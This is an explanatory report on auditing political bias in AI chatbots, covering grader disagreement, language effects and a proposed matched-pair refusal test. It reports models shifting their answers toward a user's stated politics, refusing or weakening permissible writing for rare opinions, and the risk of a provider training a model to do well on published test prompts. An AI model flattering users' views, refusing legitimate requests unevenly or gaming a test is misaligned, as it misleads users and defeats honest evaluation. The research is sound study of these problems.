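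A larger comparison found more disagreement. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), a study of political neutrality, had three AI models grade 2,419 pairs of responses for and against various positions. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2%. At those rates, the two would agree about 84% of the time by chance. They agreed only slightly more often than that, with an agreement score of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

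Hall objects in particular to companies using their own models as judges, which he compares to students marking their own exams. He also reports that AI grades of political bias often differ from the public's. Amayuelas and colleagues found that Cohere's Command A rated its own responses 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did. For Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini, the difference was under half a point. A company's grader is therefore not always lenient to its own model, but each grader needs to be checked for leniency.

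Even with the same grader model, different instructions can change the result. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, asked GPT-5.1 to explain matched situations, such as a black employee and a white employee whose colleagues keep interrupting them. Some versions named the groups, and others described only each person's role and standing at work. Three methods of scoring the same explanations gave these average differences between the two sides, with higher numbers meaning a larger difference:

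| Scoring method | Groups named | Only roles described |
|---|---|---|
| An older single score | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Instructions listing features to look for | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Direct comparison of the two explanations | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Naming the groups made the explanations more unequal by the first method but less unequal by the other two. Han also found cases where readers noticed a difference that a single score did not show, such as whose complaint the model treated as serious. The study covered only 32 sets of situations and looked at social groups rather than political opinions, but graders of political slant have to make the same kind of judgment.

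AI graders may be least reliable when judging far-left and far-right views. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news by political leaning. The models correctly identified only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content, and they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. A grader that can't recognise an extreme position is unlikely to judge reliably whether another model has described it fairly.

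### Who the model thinks is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether models adjust their politics to the person asking. In April 2026 they gave six models multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. They then repeated 500 of the most partisan ones, adding a sentence in which the asker claimed a political identity. The table shows how often the answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans, with the range across the six models:

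| Stated identity of the asker | Answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican identity lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, leaving every model closer to Republicans on most questions. The Democratic identity raised it by only 10 to 17 points. On a finer measure, based on the distance between a model's answers and those of each party's supporters, the average shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left.

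Part of the imbalance arises because the models started on the left and had little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel also suspect that the models treated an asker who gave no identity as someone who wanted left-leaning answers. When they asked the models which answer this asker was hoping for, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. When asked to describe the asker, the models usually suggested a researcher, pollster or academic.

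The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because of how the added sentence was worded. A model could take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" as an instruction to answer like a Republican. The researchers accept that instruction-following probably explains part of the effect but argue that it can't explain all of it, because the models already expected a left-leaning asker when the prompt gave no identity.

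A single score for a model's politics measures only how it answers one kind of user. The Post's test has this limitation because its prompt did not vary who was asking. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests partly avoid it by including questions written from different political perspectives.

The same tendency could mislead people about how a model treats a rare opinion. A model may encourage someone who says they support parliamentary lotteries, yet never mention the idea to someone who asks a plain question about elections. This is a guess, because Törnberg and Schimmel also tested several other kinds of asker, including think-tank researchers, a student and a retiree, but none who declared a rare opinion.

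### The language of the question

Amayuelas and colleagues asked whether a model's idea of neutral stays the same from one language to another. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics and measured each combination in three steps:

1. The model wrote ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten that were meant to be neutral.
2. Software converted the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and learned to separate the supporting passages from the opposing ones.
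3. The researchers placed the neutral passages on the resulting scale, from −1 (like the opposing passages) to +1 (like the supporting ones). The average is the model's "neutral point".

This method needs no outside definition of left or right, because it compares each model with its own arguments in the same language.

Language mattered much more than the choice of model. Of the variation that followed a consistent pattern, 62% involved the language and 12% involved the model. On democracy, the average neutral point in Arabic was 1.67 units closer to the supporting side than in Japanese. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a provider could not fix the problem by shifting all its Arabic answers in one direction.

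However, the consistent pattern accounted for only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% came from differences between passages on the same topic in the same language, mainly because the prompts were worded differently. One answer is therefore weak evidence of a model's position in any language.

Translation might explain part of the language effect, since the researchers used only one translation of each phrase. Replacing a word such as "about" with "regarding" moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. The software's placement of individual passages matched human judgments only moderately, though its averages for whole topics matched them more closely.

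The study also used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the supporting and opposing passages directly. The grader rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven, and the supporting side got more help 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. The imbalance was worst for gender, immigration and environmental policies. The models also hedged more when they argued against a position, and refused to argue against one 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one.

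A chatbot that scores well in English may not do so in Swahili or Thai. OpenAI says early results suggest that the main kinds of bias are similar across regions, but their strength and direction could still vary.

### Views outside both camps

Suppose a tester scores an answer about elections as −1 if it gives only left-leaning arguments, +1 if it gives only right-leaning ones and 0 if it gives both. An answer that gives both scores 0 whether it fairly describes the case for choosing officials by lottery or calls the idea a joke. Asking more questions would not reveal this difference, because the scale doesn't measure it.

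Anthropic's pairs have the same gap, because a model can write excellent essays for Democrats and Republicans without being tested on a third position. OpenAI's test could in principle do better, since it counts leaving out legitimate viewpoints as asymmetric coverage. But its topics come largely from the two parties' platforms, and a grader is unlikely to penalize an answer for omitting a lottery if no reference answer includes one.

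Sakhawat and colleagues argue for measuring slant on several dimensions instead of one. They found that closed models were much more progressive on cultural questions than models with published weights. Separate economic and cultural scales would help someone whose opinions cancel out on a single scale, such as a person who wants high taxes and traditional families. They would not help the supporter of lotteries, whose proposal is neither economic nor cultural.

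The language study comes closest to testing an unusual position. For one of its 14 topics, models had to argue against democratic governance. The grader rated more than 82% of those pairs even-handed, so the models did not generally undermine the argument. But an essay against democratic governance could be a familiar complaint about gridlock or populism, which is much easier to write than a case for a specific alternative.

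Measuring only the gap between two sides also hides how much help each side got. Suppose a reader scores essays out of ten for persuasiveness. The first model's essays for the two sides get 9 and 9, the second's get 4 and 4, and the third's get 9 and 7. The first two models tie on even-handedness and the third comes last, although its essays for both sides were far more persuasive than the second model's.

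Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives could even rank the second model above the first, if the second model's essays were weak because they were full of caveats. In its system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic treats a higher score as better. That makes sense for a question such as whether to raise taxes, where a reader benefits from hearing the other side, but less sense for a persuasive essay, where the user asked for one side and would have to delete the other. Anthropic's headline scores combine both kinds of task, so the near-doubling from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 could mean better-informed readers, weaker essays or some of each.

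## A test that could separate neutrality from discrimination

Suppose a chatbot writes a leaflet defending elections to the British parliament but refuses to write one arguing for choosing members by lottery instead. The refusal could come from a general rule that the model applies evenly, a general rule that it applies unevenly, or a rule or habit that targets this opinion. If the model instead writes a poor leaflet for the lottery, it may have learned from very little text on the subject. These explanations predict different results, so a tester can compare them by changing one part of the request at a time.

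### What each explanation predicts

A provider might forbid leaflets that urge people to break into buildings. If the model applies this rule evenly, it will refuse every such leaflet, whatever the cause, and it will write the lottery leaflet once the user removes the call to break in. Lottery supporters could still receive more refusals overall if they request more leaflets that urge break-ins.

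If the model applies the rule unevenly, it might treat "storm the town hall" as a figure of speech when supporters of elections use it and as a threat when supporters of a lottery do. The two groups would then get different responses to requests of equal risk, but the difference would disappear when neither request contained anything the rule covers. A rule aimed at the opinion would affect even a polite letter to a newspaper.

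If the cause is a lack of training text, the model should mostly produce weak writing rather than refusals. The writing should improve if the user pastes in a briefing with the best arguments for a lottery. The model should also write badly about other rare ideas that hardly anyone objects to, such as dividing the day into ten hours.

| Explanation | Requests of equal risk | Polite letters with nothing risky in them | Effect of adding a briefing |
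|---|---|---|---|
| General rule, applied evenly | Equal refusals | The model writes both well | Small |
| General rule, applied unevenly | More refusals for the rare opinion | The model writes both well | Small |
| Rule or habit aimed at the opinion | More refusals for the rare opinion | The model refuses or weakens the rare side | Small |
| Too little training text | Few refusals, but weaker writing for the rare opinion | Weaker writing for the rare opinion | Large |

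Several causes can operate at once. A model trained on little text about choosing officials by lottery might misclassify a call to end elections as a call to end democracy, and refuse the request under a rule against extremism. In that case, briefing the model on the proposal could reduce refusals as well as improve the writing.

### Choosing the opinions

The tester could take opinions from surveys, which show how many people hold each one. Törnberg and Schimmel used 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, but compared the models' answers with those of Democrats and Republicans rather than those of small minorities. To test rare opinions, the tester could pair answers that fewer than 5% of people chose with the most popular answer to the same question.

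However, small percentages are unreliable. In a survey of 1,000 people, 2% is 20 people, and some of them may have misread the question or been joking. Asking them again later would identify many of these false answers. Surveys also leave out ideas that their writers didn't think of, so the tester could collect proposals from small campaigns and survey the public about them.

A lawyer in the country where the imaginary user lives should confirm that both opinions and the requested texts would be lawful there. Some of the rare opinions should be as mild as the ten-hour day. If every rare opinion were also alarming, the tester could not tell whether the model was reacting to how rare the opinions were or how alarming they were.

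### Varying the request

Each pair should appear in several tasks, such as an explanation of the arguments, a social media post and a protest flyer, because models that readily explain an opinion may refuse to write a post supporting it. Requests for both sides should also use the same set of wordings.

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave models forced choices, such as whether to save five young people or six old ones. They then added a short cue, usually a single sentence, in favour of one option, and separately added a matching cue for the other. The cues changed how often the models chose an option by 12 to 18 percentage points on average.

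On two of the three sets of questions, about 40% of the cases that had seemed neutral were lopsided, because one cue shifted the model's answers more easily than the opposite cue did. A model could likewise treat elections and lotteries equally in plain requests, but unequally once users say which side they support. Blandfort and colleagues also repeated the plain questions, and the results moved by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. Testers need such repeats to know how much of a difference is due to chance.

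The test should also vary who the user says they are. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with scripted users who were identical apart from a randomly assigned political identity. Most of the users revealed a view in small talk, then asked the model for its position and pressed it twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 shifted its position towards the user's view, while Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else.

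Averaging Claude's answers would have hidden this difference between users. All six models adapted to the user when the subject was pineapple on pizza, so they could have done the same on abortion. But Timoneda counted a balanced answer that took no position as a refusal, so the 35% figure does not show how often Claude would help someone write about abortion.

Users can also reveal who they are through dialect, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares the effects of dialect with those of an explicit user profile. The test should also vary the language of the request. Timoneda cites research in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian but only 19% in English. A translator who doesn't know the test's purpose should translate both sides, since a harsher word on one side could cause a gap by itself.

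Timoneda published the topics, scripts and scoring method before collecting the data. Doing the same here would prevent the tester from quietly dropping pairs that contradict the expected result.

### Judging the responses

For each response, the tester should record refusal, avoidance, hedging and quality separately, because a single count depends heavily on its definition. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) told its AI judge not to count a text as a refusal if it could itself be a social media post, even a moralising one. That definition was sensible for removing unusable texts from the study's data, but it would count a post attacking lotteries as compliance with a request to defend them. *Dialect vs Demographics* counted even a request for clarification as a refusal, because its instructions demanded a one-sentence completion.

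*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three ways to detect refusals automatically: searching for phrases such as "I cannot", using a classifier trained for the purpose, and asking a language model. A phrase search would miss a post that argues the wrong side without using any of those phrases. The paper also recommends a statistical test of whether a model's labels can replace human ones. A second AI judge is another useful check. When Kim and colleagues used one in their study of jokes, 42 of the 44 pairs of groups showed a gap in the same direction as with the first judge.

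People who hold an opinion should rate the quality of the writing that defends it, since they are likely to notice a caricature or a missing argument. A lottery supporter, for example, could say whether she would sign the leaflet. The raters should not know which model wrote the text.

The two groups of raters may have different standards. Someone who has campaigned for a lottery for ten years may be harder to please than someone who has always taken elections for granted. To correct for this, the tester could have a professional writer spend an hour on a leaflet for each side, and ask each group to rate the writer's leaflet alongside the model's. The tester would then compare how far the model fell short of the writer on each side. Finding the raters would be expensive, because the tester would have to screen about 1,000 people to find 20 who hold an opinion with 2% support.

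Existing studies already contain much of this design:

| Study | What it kept the same | What it changed | What a test of rare opinions would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timoneda | The question | The user's stated views | Requests for help with writing |
| Törnberg and Schimmel | The survey question | The asker's stated identity | Requests to argue for rare answers |
| Oversight Board | The request | The government it criticised | Requests for praise |
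| Kim and colleagues | The type of joke | Who told it and who it was about | Political opinions |
| Blandfort and colleagues | The choice | The direction of a cue | Requests for political writing |
| Yadav and colleagues | The topic | Whether the request contained a political demand | Opposing demands |

### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose a tester sends a model 200 pairs of requests for leaflets, each with one rare opinion and one popular opinion on the same question. These are the invented results:

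| | Model wrote the popular side | Model refused the popular side |
|---|---|---|
| **Model wrote the minority side** | 140 | 10 |
| **Model refused the minority side** | 30 | 20 |

The model refused 25% of the minority requests (50 of 200) and 15% of the popular ones (30 of 200). McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. It uses only the 40 pairs in which the model treated the two sides differently, because the other 160 pairs give no sign of which side it favours. If *b* is the number of pairs in which it refused only the minority side and *c* the number in which it refused only the popular side, the test statistic is

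(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If the side made no difference, each unequal pair would be like a coin toss, and about 20 would fall each way. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about twice in 1,000 experiments, so the p-value is about 0.002.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the test across 9,595 scenarios and found that the traditional "exact" version was too cautious and often missed real differences. It recommends the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. With 40 unequal pairs, all the common versions give a p-value between 0.001 and 0.004. With fewer pairs, the choice can matter. In a medical study of 21 children, the standard version gave 0.034, below the usual 0.05 threshold, while the exact version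 gave 0.070, above it.

The tester should report the refusal rates as well as the p-value, because a low p-value doesn't mean the gap is large. If the tester added 1,000 harmless pairs and the model wrote both sides of every one, the p-value would stay at 0.002, but the refusal rates would fall to 4.2% and 2.5%.

The pairs also have to be independent. If the 200 pairs were 20 opinions in ten wordings each, a single disliked opinion could produce ten of the 30 one-sided refusals. There are versions of the test for such grouped data.

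Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. Testing ten models in five languages would give 50 results, and two or three would probably have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if no model were biased. Blandfort and colleagues corrected for this, which reduced the share of seemingly neutral cases counted as lopsided from 39.3% to 28.6% on one set of questions.

### Separating the pairs by risk

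McNemar's test shows that the model's refusals depended on the side, but it cannot show why. To find out, the tester could ask independent raters how likely each requested leaflet would be to cause harm if someone distributed it. The raters should do this without seeing the model's responses. Suppose they find a difference in risk in 80 of the pairs, usually because the minority leaflet seems riskier, and no difference in the other 120:

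| Pairs | Refused minority side only | Refused popular side only | Refused both | Refused neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk differs (80) | 24 | 2 | 14 | 40 |
| Risk matches (120) | 6 | 8 | 6 | 100 |
| All (200) | 30 | 10 | 20 | 140 |

In the pairs where the risk differs, the split of 24 to 2 is far too uneven to be plausibly due to chance. In the pairs where the risk matches, the model refused the popular side slightly more often. A difference this large between the two groups would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 experiments. The results therefore suggest that the model applies a rule about risk that affects rare opinions more, rather than a rule against rare opinions. The case would be stronger if the two popular leaflets that the model refused in the first group were also the riskier ones in their pairs.

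The same problem arises on social media. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They argue that an unbiased policy against misinformation could still punish one political side more if its members share more misinformation. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's account of the research, the unequal penalties do not rule out bias either.

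The matched pairs in the invented example do not rule out discrimination against the minority side, because the model refused one side and not the other in only 14 of them. It refused the minority side in six of those 14, or 43%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 71%. At 71%, the model would be refusing the minority side alone almost two and a half times as often as the popular side alone.

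A bias of two to one would also be easy to miss. With 14 unequal pairs, at least 11 would have to go against the minority side for the mid-p test to give a p-value below 0.05. If the true ratio were two to one, this would happen only about 26% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the bias, the tester would need about 70 unequal pairs, which at the rate in the example would take about 600 pairs with matching risk.

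A balanced total can also hide discrimination against one opinion. If all six one-sided refusals in the matched group concerned the lottery, its supporters would have good reason to complain, even though the model refused eight popular leaflets on other subjects. The tester should then run many more pairs on the lottery alone.

### When the risk ratings are biased

The conclusion depends on how the raters judge risk. If they call lotteries dangerous because the idea is unfamiliar, discrimination against lotteries will look like a response to danger.

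*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this problem with a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many black employees and had little to do with their ability to do the job. A statistician who compared only employees with the same education might have found no racial gap in promotions, because the comparison would have removed the effect of the unfair requirement. Risk ratings can hide discrimination in the same way if they contain the prejudice the tester is looking for.

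Leaving out a real risk causes the opposite error. A provider might know that people have used one campaign's leaflets to organise attacks. If the raters don't know this, they may rate that campaign's leaflet as no riskier than another's, and a justified refusal would then look like bias.

Jung and colleagues recommend estimating each person's risk from all the available information, comparing how decision-makers treated people of equal risk, and then checking how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the conclusion. Using this method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, they found that officers searched black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying them. The gaps were much larger than those from a standard analysis that controlled for every recorded factor.

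Their method is harder to apply to chatbots. Police recorded whether a search had found a weapon, so the researchers could base their risk estimates on actual outcomes. Nobody keeps a similar record of what happens after a chatbot writes a leaflet, and for a rare opinion there may be no past leaflets to study.

The tester can still check how many rating mistakes would change the conclusion. Suppose the raters wrongly rated the minority leaflet as riskier in 13 of the 24 pairs where the model refused only that side. Moving those pairs to the matched group would change its counts from 6 and 8 to 19 and 8, with a p-value of about 0.04, which would suggest discrimination. With 12 mistakes, the p-value would be just above 0.05. Whether 13 mistakes are plausible depends on who the raters were and what they knew.

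Hiding the opinion from the raters is one way to reduce bias. They could read "a leaflet urging supporters of [cause] to gather outside [building]" and judge only the action. This wouldn't work when the opinion itself is dangerous, as with a leaflet telling people with diabetes to stop taking insulin.

Another way is to require agreement among people who usually disagree. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used Community Notes, a system on the social media platform X that identifies misleading posts through agreement across a diverse group of users. Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Tech Policy Press reports that Mosleh and colleagues similarly used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, along with ratings from fact-checkers.

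These methods make it harder to blame the result on raters from one party, but they help less with rare opinions. Democrats and Republicans might both rate replacing elections with a lottery as dangerous because they haven't thought much about it. The panel should include people who hold the rare opinion, and the tester should publish their ratings separately. Those people may underestimate the danger of their own cause, so their ratings shouldn't decide the matter either.

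### What only providers can supply

Even a large, careful outside test would leave the cause of a gap uncertain because, as Timoneda points out, developers disclose only part of how they shape their models' political answers. The model's own explanations are a poor substitute for full disclosure, since Dai and colleagues found them inconsistent across similar material.

A provider could disclose which rule led to each refusal. This is easiest when a separate filter blocked the text, because the provider can record which category triggered the filter. When the model learned to refuse during training, such a record may not exist. The provider could still publish the instructions it gave to the people or models that rated similar responses.

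Comparing classifier scores would reveal differences that may not show up in refusals. Suppose a filter blocks text that scores above 0.7, and polite leaflets score 0.65 on average if they support a lottery and 0.20 if they support elections. The filter would allow most of both, so refusal rates might show no gap. But a slightly stricter threshold would block many of the lottery leaflets and hardly any of the election leaflets.

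Refusal logs would show how often real users encounter the problem, which invented prompts cannot do. To protect privacy, the provider could publish totals for each subject rather than conversations. Even totals might expose people if only five users in a country had asked about an opinion, so an independent researcher might have to examine the rarest cases confidentially.

Switching off one safeguard at a time would provide the most informative evidence. A provider could run the 200 pairs with its usual system, again without the filter, and again with a different system prompt. If removing the filter reduced the minority-only refusals from 30 to 12 and left the popular-only refusals at 10, the filter would account for most of the gap. The provider could also test a version of the model from before its safety training.

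SpeechMap's retest of Grok 4 Fast and OpenAI's own test of safe completions showed that such comparisons are practical. Outsiders can do some of this work by switching off the cloud services' filters, as the Oversight Board did. Researchers can go further with models whose weights are public. Yadav and colleagues removed political information from a model's internal representation of a prompt while trying to preserve the rest of the prompt's meaning.

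SpeechMap publishes its data and code, so anyone can check its results. But a provider could also train a model to do well on the published prompts. A tester could avoid this by keeping some prompt pairs secret until the test is over.

Outsiders still have limited access to the providers' own evidence. The Future of Free Speech found in 2025 that the providers it reviewed did not disclose their reinforcement learning processes. The Oversight Board has asked AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect their models' outputs, and to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal. US federal agencies can already ask vendors which outputs their filters restrict, but this right does not extend to the public or independent researchers.

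The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), which compares chatbots across companies, languages and elections, notes that chatbots are difficult to treat as platforms under EU rules. A researcher who wants a chatbot's refusal logs may therefore need the provider's cooperation.
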